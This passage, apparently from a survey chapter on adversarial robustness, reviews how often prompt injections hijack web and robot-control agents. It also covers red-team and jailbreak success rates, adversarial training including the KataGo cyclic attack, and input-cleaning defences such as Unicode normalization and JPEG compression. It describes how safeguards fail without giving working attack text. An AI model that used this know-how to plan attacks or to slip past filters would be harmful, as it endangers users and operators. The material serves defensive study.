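Suppose a weak agent reaches the text half the time, starts on the task in 60 percent of those cases and finishes 10 percent of what it starts. The adversary gains control 3 percent of the time. A more capable agent might reach the text 95 percent of the time and finish 90 percent of what it starts. If it starts just as often after reading the text, the adversary gains control 51 percent of the time. But if its developer has trained it to resist, so that it starts in only 2 percent of those cases, the figure falls to 1.7 percent.

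An agent's capability seems to affect the first and last of these steps. In StakeBench, attacks of one type on BrowserUse succeeded 71 percent of the time when the agent began at the shop's home page, and 97 percent when it began at the planted text. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference, roughly a quarter of the attacks, to mistakes the agent made on the way to that text. In WASP, o1 completed about one in five of the adversary's tasks that it started, compared with about one in fifteen for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

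The middle step varies a lot between models, and it doesn't follow capability closely. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as GPT-4o but carried out the adversary's goal less than a quarter as often. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. To succeed, they had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, give a final answer that hid it. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also highly capable. Across the 13 models, capability and resistance were only weakly related.

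Some attacks succeeded against every model in the competition. An adversary who made 200 independent attempts, each with a 0.5 percent chance of success, would succeed at least once about 63 percent of the time. However, the participants had some advantages over most real adversaries, since they could see the agent's conversation with the user and knew exactly which action to cause.

Nguyen and colleagues also found only a weak correlation (−0.28) between a model's score on a test of general knowledge and how often it was hijacked. Higher-scoring models were hijacked slightly less often, which is the opposite of what one would expect if capability mainly helped the adversary, but with 19 models the result could easily be due to chance.

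None of these results shows whether an agent resisted an attack or could not carry it out. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Harness Matters* by pairing each attack with a harmless task that needs the same interaction, such as clicking a download button. They count a failed attack as a successful defence only if the agent can do the harmless task. They tested six harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a browser, with seven models each.

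The Skyvern 2.0 harness could handle 85 percent of the interactions, more than any other harness, but it resisted only 58 percent of the attacks it could carry out. Agent-E could handle 61 percent of the interactions and resisted 80 percent of the attacks. Wu and colleagues excluded attacks that an agent couldn't carry out, so Agent-E's higher resistance rate isn't due to inability. A developer could therefore make an agent less secure by switching to a more capable harness without changing the model.

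In the part of this test that covers prompt injection, attacks succeeded 36 percent of the time against the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the same rate as against the older GPT-4o. The rate for Opus 4.5 in the competition was 0.5 percent, but the two tests measure different things. Wu and colleagues include pages that contain a trap but no planted instruction, such as a credit-card field in a form for choosing courses. These traps worked on some harnesses about as often as explicit instructions did. Training a model to ignore planted instructions may not stop it from filling in a field it has no reason to fill in.

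Other tests confirm that a model has no single rate of vulnerability. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 13 percent of tasks, compared with 42 to 53 percent in StakeBench. Most of these results come from models at least a generation older than the strongest ones available in December 2026. The results suggest that incompetence protects agents much less than it did in 2024, and that training to resist attacks has replaced it as protection in some models but not in others.

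### Robots

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", into a stream of small movements. An adversary might alter what the camera sees, for example with a printed pattern, either to spoil the task or to force a particular motion.

One bad movement as the gripper closes on the cup may be enough to make the robot fail its task. To force a chosen motion, an attacker has to steer many movements in a row, and each one changes what the camera sees next. If an attack produced the right movement 95 percent of the time and had to do so 50 times in a row, it would complete the motion only about 8 percent of the time. This exaggerates the difficulty, because real motions tolerate some error. The two goals still need separate measurements, because a robot that drops every cup may be very hard to steer. The first measurement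 is the increase in failed tasks compared with undisturbed runs, and the second is how closely the robot follows the attacker's chosen path.

The difference may be much smaller when a language model controls the robot by writing code, because the adversary can again describe the action in words. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested recent OpenAI models in this role, including GPT-6 Astra at three levels of reasoning effort. Planted instructions succeeded 82 to 91 percent of the time, and no model refused a task or asked for confirmation in any recorded run.

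Across all types of attack, the success rate against GPT-6 Astra rose from 72 percent at low reasoning effort to 94 percent at high effort. Success with planted instructions varied little, so most of the increase probably came from other cases, such as users who openly asked for something harmful. The test also seems to have been small. The percentages would fit as few as 11 runs with planted instructions at each setting, and the difference between 82 and 91 percent would then be a single run. This is too little evidence to tell whether more reasoning is another capability that helps an adversary control a robot through planted text, but it does suggest that recent models can still be very easy to control this way.

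## Testing for failures and training on the ones found

A few runs can show that an attack works, but showing that a model rarely fails takes far more runs. Developers can test a model on random inputs, planned variations or inputs found by a deliberate search, and then train it on the failures they find. This makes models more reliable, but a determined adversary can often still find failures the developers missed.

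### What random tests can rule out

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 inputs at random from those a model receives in use, and the model handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. That probability drops below 5 percent once $p$ is above about 0.03 percent, so the developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is lower than that. After $n$ tests without a failure, the upper limit at the same confidence level is about $3/n$.

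For a widely used model, 0.03 percent is a weak limit. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 0.03 percent would mean 300,000 daily failures. The table shows the chance that random tests reveal at least one failure.

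| Share of inputs that fail | 10,000 tests | 1,000,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The $3/n$ limit holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If the developer sells the model to a new group of users, the old tests no longer support the limit. The tests also give little protection against an adversary, who needs only one input that makes the model fail. Even an adversary who sends random inputs to a model that fails on one in a million has a 63 percent chance of success after a million tries. At one query per second, that takes less than 12 days.

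The developer could run a million tests too, but would then have to separate real failures from grading mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, one language model graded the answers and another reviewed those marked wrong. According to Kelly and colleagues, the reviewer judged that about 0.3 percent of all answers might have been wrongly marked as failures. At that rate, a million tests would produce about 3,000 false alarms, and the developer would have to find a one-in-a-million failure among them.

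### Planned variations

A corruption benchmark applies a fixed list of changes, such as blur, noise or pixelation, to ordinary test photographs. D'Amour and colleagues' pixelated ImageNet images are an example. These tests take little work to build because the correct labels stay the same. A shift benchmark, such as ObjectNet, uses new photographs from a different source, and people have to collect and label them. Both kinds miss changes their builders didn't think of. A developer can also train on the listed corruptions, which may raise the score without making the model better at handling other corruptions.

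Testers can also vary one input systematically, for instance by renaming the people in a question, reordering its clauses or moving the objects in a picture. They can't try every combination, because a question with ten features that can each be set five ways has nearly 10 million versions.

*Humanity's First Exam* used three such variants for each original question. Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to every question, or 3,264 per model. If $c$ of the six answers were correct, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is

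$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

A model that answers correctly five times out of six scores 83 percent on the usual single-try measure but 33 percent on this one. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a group gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct. The five best models averaged 85.8 percent on this group measure. The table shows two of them, one from each end of the range, and three weaker models.

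| Model | Single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

Small differences between models on single tries become large when every answer has to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Testing each question once would find all of the consistent failures but miss many of the occasional ones.

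Testing one version of a question also reveals little about the others. For the 12 best models, 61 to 85 percent of the groups with any failure had only one question that the model ever got wrong. A tester who tried one question from such a group would have had a one-in-four chance of picking that question. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right in 80.5 percent of groups, only slightly more than the 77.4 percent expected if failures on the four questions were unrelated. So when a model failed, it usually had the skill that the group tested but got one question wrong because of some detail in it.

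Different models often failed on the same question. In one group of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three questions together had 11 wrong answers. An adversary who finds a failure on one model therefore has a good chance of reusing it on another. Some of this overlap may come from how the researchers selected the questions.

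More computation helps with some of these failures. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.1 percent on the stricter measure at low reasoning effort and 80.5 percent at high effort. Its score on the visual questions alone rose by only about 3 points. The small gain matters because mistakes in reading images made up 73 percent of the 18 models' wrong answers.

### Searching for failures

Security testers often use fuzzing, which sends a program large numbers of randomly altered inputs. Many fuzzers keep and further alter the inputs that make the program run new parts of its code. This works well for finding crashes in the software around a model, such as the one caused by a prompt made of special tokens. It is less useful for finding wrong answers. A classifier runs the same code on every photograph, so the search needs some other sign that it is getting closer to a failure.

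*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests models trained on sequences of chess moves by trying to make them reply with an illegal move, using only legal moves against them. One adversary plays the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another plays the legal move to which the model gives the lowest probability, which leads to unfamiliar positions without aiming for an error. Comparing both with an opponent that plays random legal moves separates the effect of unfamiliarity from that of a deliberate search for errors.

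A search that keeps only the worst failures may return many versions of the same one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method, MADRID, that instead searches for varied situations in which game-playing agents fail. It takes relatively little compute because it needs neither gradients nor a newly trained adversary.

Developers also use red teams, which are people or programs that try to make a model misbehave. Their results depend a lot on whether they adapt their attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that in campaigns of 50,000 attempts to disguise harmful requests, at most 0.2 percent of attempts succeeded, while adaptive attacks did far better. AutoDojo found a similar difference for agents with its adaptive adversary. An adversary who needs only one success would still get 100 from 50,000 attempts at a rate of 0.2 percent.

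Red-team results can also go out of date quickly. In the same study, the overall attack success rate rose from 2.72 percent for Claude Fable 5 to 8.19 percent for the next minor version, Fable 5.1. The rate for Claude Opus 4.8 was 5.76 percent. For attacks that tried to persuade the model with a single message, the success rate rose from 0.42 percent for Fable 5 to 7.63 percent for Fable 5.1. A developer who relied on the tests of Fable 5 would have greatly underestimated the risk from Fable 5.1.

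Some of the change occurred because Fable 5.1 refused fewer prompts. It answered 76.4 percent of a matched set of adversarial prompts, while Fable 5 answered 56.1 percent. The drop in refusals explained much of the difference in success rates for attacks that search through many rewrites of a prompt. It didn't explain the increase for persuasion, which remained when the researchers counted only the prompts each model answered.

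### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A language model may answer a prompt safely once and harmfully the next time. Jones and colleagues use this variation to estimate the risk of failures that never appear in testing. They measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A test that records only whether a failure occurred barely distinguishes a probability of one in a thousand from one in a billion, but the difference is useful for forecasting.

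Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows

$$\log_{10}\frac{1}{Q(n)} = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose $Q(100)$ is one in 100 million and $Q(1{,}000)$ is one in 10,000. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4, as $n$ increased tenfold. If the pattern continues, $Q(10{,}000)$ will be 1 percent and $Q(100{,}000)$ will be 10 percent. A developer who ran 1,000 queries once each would very probably see no failure, yet the forecast warns that a larger set of queries will contain some that fail regularly.

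They tested this mainly on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. Forecasts of the riskiest query's elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, the forecasts were that close 86 percent of the time. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ones, were too low 72 percent of the time.

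Small risks add up over many queries, so Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one query produces a harmful answer.

Measuring elicitation probabilities can take a lot of computation. Finding the probability of one exact text takes a single run of the model, since the model calculates a probability for each token. But to count any answer that contained useful instructions, Jones and colleagues had to generate at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in total. They suggest stopping early on queries that are clearly not among the riskiest.

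The forecasts rely on future queries coming from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test them against distribution shift or against adversaries who change their queries in response to the model. The ten riskiest queries may also give no warning of an isolated fault, such as a single token that always triggers a failure, if nothing in the test resembles that token. A deliberate search could find such a fault, but it might also search the wrong kind of input and miss the fault, or find other failures too rare to matter in ordinary use.

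### Testing for a chosen behaviour

A specific failure can't be more common than failure in general, so finding it with random tests takes at least as many inputs. Suppose an agent gets 3 percent of its tasks wrong and, once in a million tasks, sends money to a stranger. In 10,000 random tests, the developer will see about 300 errors and can estimate the general error rate well, but has only a 1 percent chance of seeing such a payment. The developer may learn almost nothing about that failure from the 300 ordinary errors.

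A deliberate search can make a specific failure easier to test for than failure in general. If the failure is an unwanted payment, the tester can try to cause that payment and write a program to check whether the money left the account, whereas checking a long answer for any error may require an expert. Targeting one wrong label after another can even find more errors overall, as it did in Croce and Hein's image experiments.

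Choosing which behaviours to test is the harder problem. If a classifier has 1,000 possible labels, testing one photograph for every wrong label takes 999 searches. An agent's possible actions have no such limit, and a list like AgentDojo's 27 adversary goals covers only a tiny part of them. A developer can therefore test one feared action thoroughly and still know little about the action an adversary will pick.

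A test's results also depend on how the tester defines the behaviour. Testing for one exact text takes little compute, but Jones and colleagues point out that it misses answers that give the same dangerous instructions in a different word order.

Some specific errors are easy to predict. In about 8 percent of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, missing the detail the researchers had changed. An adversary can alter a famous riddle so that its standard answer is wrong, and the model may still give that answer. A tester can look for such errors the same way, without running a search for each possible wrong answer.

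### Adversarial training and its costs

Developers often use the failures they find as new training examples. Adversarial training does this automatically by searching for failures throughout the training process. For an image classifier, it replaces the ordinary average loss with

$$\min_f \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\;\ell(f(x_i+\delta), y_i)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the change to each photograph that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the defence, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed photographs. In practice, the algorithm takes a batch of photographs and repeats these steps:

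1. Start from a small random perturbation of each photograph.
2. Change the pixels several times in the direction that raises the loss, keeping the total change within the limit.
3. Update the weights using the changed photographs and their correct labels.

Each round of pixel changes takes about as much computation as an ordinary weight update, so training with ten rounds per batch takes about 11 times as much as usual. Using fewer rounds saves computation but may leave the model open to stronger attacks. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified defences, recounts how researchers used adversarial training to stop single-step attacks, which led others to develop multi-step attacks.

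Adversarial training does not guarantee that a model will withstand every perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta$, because the search may miss the worst one. It also does little to protect the model against changes outside $\Delta$. For example, a classifier trained to resist tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when someone puts a sticker on a road sign.

Accuracy under attack is still well below ordinary accuracy, even for small images. In Schwinn and colleagues' 2021 study, 17 of the classifiers shared so many errors that none of them could have kept more than about 75 percent accuracy under attack, on a task with only ten labels. Later classifiers may do better, but after several years of work this training was still far from solving the problem.

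Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, because a model that learns to ignore the fragile patterns Ilyas and colleagues described loses useful information.

*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested adversarial training on a model that works out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. Ten rounds of training reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs from about 96 to 94.5 percent. Successful attacks on its main weak point fell from 36,610 to 1,339. But a new attacker trained against the improved model found a different weak point, which then accounted for most of the successful attacks.

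### Training language models against attackers

Language models can learn from attackers in a similar way. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains two models together, one to write harmful requests that get past the other's safeguards and one to resist them. The table compares how often several attack methods got a harmful answer from the defending model after this training, from the original model, and from a model trained with an earlier method called Self-RedTeam.

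| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

Like the attacker used in the new training, PAIR and TAP write prompts that a person can read. The new method cut their success rates by about four fifths or more. But it did no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG, which searches for effective strings of tokens. The new method therefore seems to protect best against attacks that resemble those used in training.

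All three attacks adjust their prompts to the target model, which makes them a better test than a fixed list of prompts. However, they existed before the defence, so training a new attacker against the finished model would be a harder test.

### The Go experiments

Researchers have applied this harder test to Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) argue that it should be unusually easy to build a robust system for Go, because the best programs play far better than people, each turn allows only a limited set of moves, and playing well already means preparing for an opponent who wants to win.

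KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. It then searches possible continuations. Each step of this search is called a visit, and more visits make KataGo stronger. It learned mainly by playing against itself.

In earlier work, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Their adversary won 97 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 72 percent when KataGo used 10 million. Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs easily defeat it, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*.

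The adversary wins with a cyclic attack, in which it gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the ring but fails to detect the danger, and it keeps predicting a win for many moves after its position is irreversibly lost. Amateurs can learn to see the threat, and a human expert can carry out such attacks without a computer's help.

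A Go adversary can use any mistake that makes KataGo lose. A game normally has only two results, so causing an error and causing the chosen result are the same goal, as with a spam filter that has two labels. The defender has to prepare for every type of position that KataGo misjudges, because the adversary needs only one.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, training new adversaries against each defended program. The table's last column compares the computation used to train each adversary, including the earlier network it started from, with that used to train the program it attacked.

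| Defence | Adversary | Visits by defended program | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
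| Known positions, May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions based on the cyclic attack. The improved program defended well against the original adversary. But a new variant of the attack beat the December 2023 version in 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536 visits, so more search reduced the weakness but did not remove it.

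Another adversary found the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops KataGo from recapturing. The developer added positions from both new attacks to the training data, but another cyclic adversary won even more often against the May 2024 version. The later adversary may have been better, so this doesn't show that the extra training made KataGo weaker.

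Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In each defence round, KataGo played 18 percent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Using 256 visits, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of games against the adversary it had trained on, and it usually beat the earlier ones too. But after nine rounds, another adversary beat KataGo in 42 percent of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

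The researchers also trained an adversary separately, starting from an early version of the original one. It too learned a cyclic attack, and won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. So the nine rounds did protect KataGo, at least against an adversary with limited resources. They also increased the resources needed to find new attacks when KataGo used many visits.

In total, this defence took about 30 percent more computation to train, including the adversaries, than the original KataGo network. Most of the extra computation went into finding attacks, which took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. The defended program also became weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66 percent of games to the original network when both sides used 4,096 visits. A perfect Go player would have no such trade-off, so the loss of strength came from this way of training and not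 from the game itself.

KataGo used a convolutional network, whose small filters might have trouble recognising a large ring of stones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program based on a vision transformer. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. With twice as many visits, it still lost 78 percent of its games to an adapted cyclic adversary.

This adversary had used more computation in total than the transformer program, most of it on the earlier adversary it was built from. But at 512 visits, the program also lost 2.5 percent of its games against the original adversary, which had never trained against it, so convolutional networks can't be the only source of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only itself may rarely meet large rings. They don't rule out that a much deeper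 transformer would solve the problem.

### Later results in Go

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained two networks on a million human games, one purely convolutional and one combining convolutional and transformer layers. Each network then played 720 games against the original cyclic adversary, starting from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70.4 percent of its games, and the combined network lost 23.9 percent.

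This suggests that architecture can affect how well a network recognises rings. However, Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their network. KataGo's updated versions also defended well against the original adversary but then often lost to a new one, so 23.9 percent probably understates how often an adversary trained against this network could win.

Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of the program. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested methods of this kind in another two-player game. These methods generally produced agents harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent. But a new adversary, trained against each finished agent in turn, eventually won more than half its games against every agent.

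KataGo's developer, David Wu, regards the basic problem as unsolved. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo*, he says that adding examples by hand has corrected the vast majority of the positions KataGo used to misjudge. But rings of stones vary in size, in the number of empty points around them and in how they interact with nearby groups, and these features can combine in too many ways for the examples to cover. Wu says people, by contrast, can often understand the idea after a few examples.

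KataGo has since adopted a transformer design of its own. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports significantly stronger play at essentially the same speed, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. The new design may also evaluate rings of stones better, but ordinary playing strength is weak evidence of that, because KataGo was already superhuman when it lost to an adversary that amateurs could beat.

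## Restricting and rewriting what the model receives

Developers can also leave a model's failures in place and block the inputs that cause them, since an adversary can't use an input that never reaches the model. A restriction rejects everything outside a permitted set, such as any file that isn't a photograph. Rewriting turns many different inputs into the same one, for example by replacing every kind of space character with an ordinary space. If $X$ is everything an adversary could send, $R$ is the rewriting step and $f$ is the model, then

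$$f(R(X)) \subseteq f(X)$$

as long as every rewritten input is one the adversary could have sent anyway. The adversary can therefore reach the same outputs as before or fewer. Fewer free choices also mean less control, since a limited number of prompts can produce only a limited number of outputs.

Suppose a model has a million possible inputs, of which 1,000 cause some error and one causes the error an adversary wants. If a restriction removes 99 percent of inputs at random, about 10 of the 1,000 will remain, but the restriction has a 99 percent chance of making the adversary's chosen error impossible. Real restrictions aren't random, though, and the input that causes the chosen error may be one that ordinary users need to send. Rewriting can also turn an input the model would have handled correctly into one it gets wrong.

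### Forms, menus and limits

A form replaces free text with fields that accept only certain values, such as a date, a quantity or a choice from a list. Someone who can enter only eight digits can't send a faulty token, an encoded request or a planted instruction. The server has to enforce these rules, because an adversary can skip the web page and send text to the server directly. The main drawback is that users can no longer ask for anything the form's designer didn't anticipate.

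A length limit helps most against attacks that need long inputs. At the rate Fort measured in a small model, replacing 100 tokens would force only about 12 output tokens. But 100 tokens is still enough to ask a model to repeat a sentence, and some harmful inputs are very short, like the three hyphens that made Claude Opus 5 write long documents. A limit on output length would work better against those. Input limits also stop people from pasting in a contract, an error log or a long piece of code when they need to.

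Limits on file type remove whole kinds of input. A service that needs only photographs can refuse PDFs, which may contain text that people can't see but a model can read. Refusing PDFs can exclude disabled users, because a blind person's screen reader can read the text in a well-made PDF but not in a photograph of the same page.

Rate limits slow down an adversary who learns by trial and error. An attack that works once in 200 tries has a 2.5 percent chance of succeeding within five tries. Zheng and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries for an untargeted image attack and 100,000 for a targeted one. At 100 queries a day, these would take 100 days and almost three years. However, an adversary can open many accounts, and a transfer attack may need no queries at all. Limits tied to an internet address can also block people at a school or office where many users share one.

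### Converting characters to a standard form

Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, often has several ways to write the same text. For example, "é" can be one character, or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines standard forms that remove such differences. One form, NFC, merges characters that should always look and behave the same. Another, NFKC, also replaces characters that look different but have related meanings, such as wide letters and superscripts.

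NFKC can change a text's meaning, for example by turning 2⁵ into 25 or 1¼ into 11/4. The Unicode Consortium recommends NFC for general text and suggests reserving forms like NFKC for restricted fields such as identifiers. Neither form replaces lookalikes from different alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a". Developers need a separate table to replace those, and another step to remove invisible characters.

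Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested this kind of cleaning on nine detectors that judge whether an AI wrote a text. They set each detector to flag 1 percent of ordinary human-written texts. When they inserted invisible characters, one detector flagged 98 percent of the human texts. Cleaning brought that rate back to 1 percent and restored 97 percent of the altered documents exactly. For texts altered with lookalike letters, cleaning brought the rates at which the detectors caught AI-written texts back to 86 to 104 percent of their original levels.

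Shill and Nandi's table had 47 pairs of lookalikes and altered 3 percent of clean documents. A much larger table from Unicode removed more of the substituted letters, but it altered 15 percent of clean documents and made four of the nine detectors flag more innocent writers. For example, it sometimes turned a lookalike of capital "I" into a lowercase "l".

Cleaning can't undo an attack that uses ordinary words, because the text contains nothing abnormal to remove. When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in AI-written texts with ordinary synonyms, the share that a detector called Binoculars caught fell from 74 percent to 30 percent.

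*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes another detector of AI-written text, found that cleaning the input works as a defence when the model is in use. But cleaning the training data as well removes the altered examples from which the model could have learned to resist such attacks.

### Scripts and code that cleaning can damage

The cleaning steps in *DeBERTa-ConPara* remove accents and all invisible formatting characters. This does little harm to most English text, but the Vietnamese word "má" (mother) becomes "ma" (ghost) without its accent. Persian uses an invisible character called the zero-width non-joiner to control how letters connect. Esfahbod (2016) listed Persian words that turn into different words without it and others that become illegible. Replacing a similar character with a space garbles text in Sinhala, Kannada and Malayalam, according to *Beyond Vanilla Fine-Tuning* (2025),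 a machine translation study.

*Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) recommends separate validation rules for each script so that legitimate multilingual text can get through. Developers may be slow to write and test these rules for languages with few customers.

Rewriting the input can also damage program code. Normalization leaves plain ASCII text unchanged, so it doesn't affect most code. Shill and Nandi also collapsed repeated spaces into one, to undo an attack that adds extra spaces between words. That would break a Python program, because Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong together. A service that handles both essays and code may therefore need different rules for each.

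Rules that block suspicious text can have similar side effects. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) used 50 made-up samples of ordinary text to test a scanner that protects shopping agents. The scanner's false alarms came from policy text in Hebrew, code that mentioned payments, and tutorials with numbered steps. It also missed instructions in two common encodings unless another program decoded them first.

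### Compressing and denoising images

JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of smooth and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern. The rounding removes many faint, fine patterns, including some adversarial ones. Another method reduces the number of brightness levels. With 16 levels instead of 256, neighbouring levels are 17 apart, so rounding usually erases a change of 2, but about one value in eight crosses a rounding boundary and changes by the full 17.

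These methods can work well against an adversary who doesn't expect them. *MissClick* (2026) attacked models that work out where to click on a screen. JPEG compression or slight blurring cut the targeted attack's success rate to below 5 percent for both models tested, and reduced the untargeted attack's success rate by less. This fits the earlier finding that errors chosen by the attacker are easier to disrupt than errors in general. Compression also lowered one model's ordinary accuracy from 84.2 to 79.3 percent, but lowered the other's by less than one percentage point.

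An adversary who knows about the compression can design the attack to survive it. Compression reduced the success rate of *DRIFT* (2026), an attack on robot-control models, to 2 percent. When the researchers included compression in their search for a perturbation, the rate rose to 28.7 percent, still well below the rate without compression. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the effects of a robot's actions, found that JPEG compression and median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, helped most against adversaries who didn't know about them. They also lost the most effectiveness against adversaries who did, because the changes they make are predictable.

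Some attacks survive changes to the input without being specially prepared for them. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) altered pictures to make six commercial models treat them as other pictures chosen by the attacker. The attack succeeded 85.5 percent of the time without a defence, 80.3 percent after JPEG compression, and 58.7 percent after a learned method cleaned the images. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) used a generative model to make attacks on robots, and these attacks weren't limited to tiny pixel changes. Even after very strong compression, they succeeded 90 and 100 percent of the time on the two models tested.

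Diffusion-based denoising adds random noise to an image, then uses a generative model to remove the noise along with any perturbation. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tested models that take images and text. The average attack success rate was about 42 percent without a defence, 29 percent with JPEG compression and 26 percent with diffusion-based denoising. Denoising takes far more computation than JPEG compression for this small extra benefit, because it runs a generative model on every image.

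Compression can also make a classifier less accurate and easier to attack. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026), it lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier on unattacked photographs from 80.1 to 66.3 percent. A standard attack left the classifier with about 1 percent accuracy on compressed photographs, compared with 10 percent on uncompressed ones. Developers therefore need to prevent an adversary from altering an image after the system has compressed it.

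### Paraphrasing text

A system can have one language model reword a message before another receives it. This should break attacks that depend on an exact string of tokens, because rewording is unlikely to preserve the string. A less invasive method, used in Tang and colleagues' repair for glitch tokens, keeps the text and changes only how it is split into tokens.

Paraphrasing is much less useful when the attack depends on the meaning of the text. A faithful paraphrase of a persuasive request is still persuasive, and the paraphrasing model may itself follow an instruction planted in the text. It may also change details that matter, such as a variable name in a program, a quotation or the exact terms of a contract.

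Shill and Nandi tried paraphrasing as a defence for a detector of AI-written text, scoring five paraphrases of each document instead of the original. The detector became less accurate because rewording removed much of the evidence it relied on. The chance that it ranked an AI-written text above a human one fell from 95 to 81 percent, and from 96 to 77 percent when an attacker had already paraphrased the AI-written text.

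### Keeping web content away from an agent

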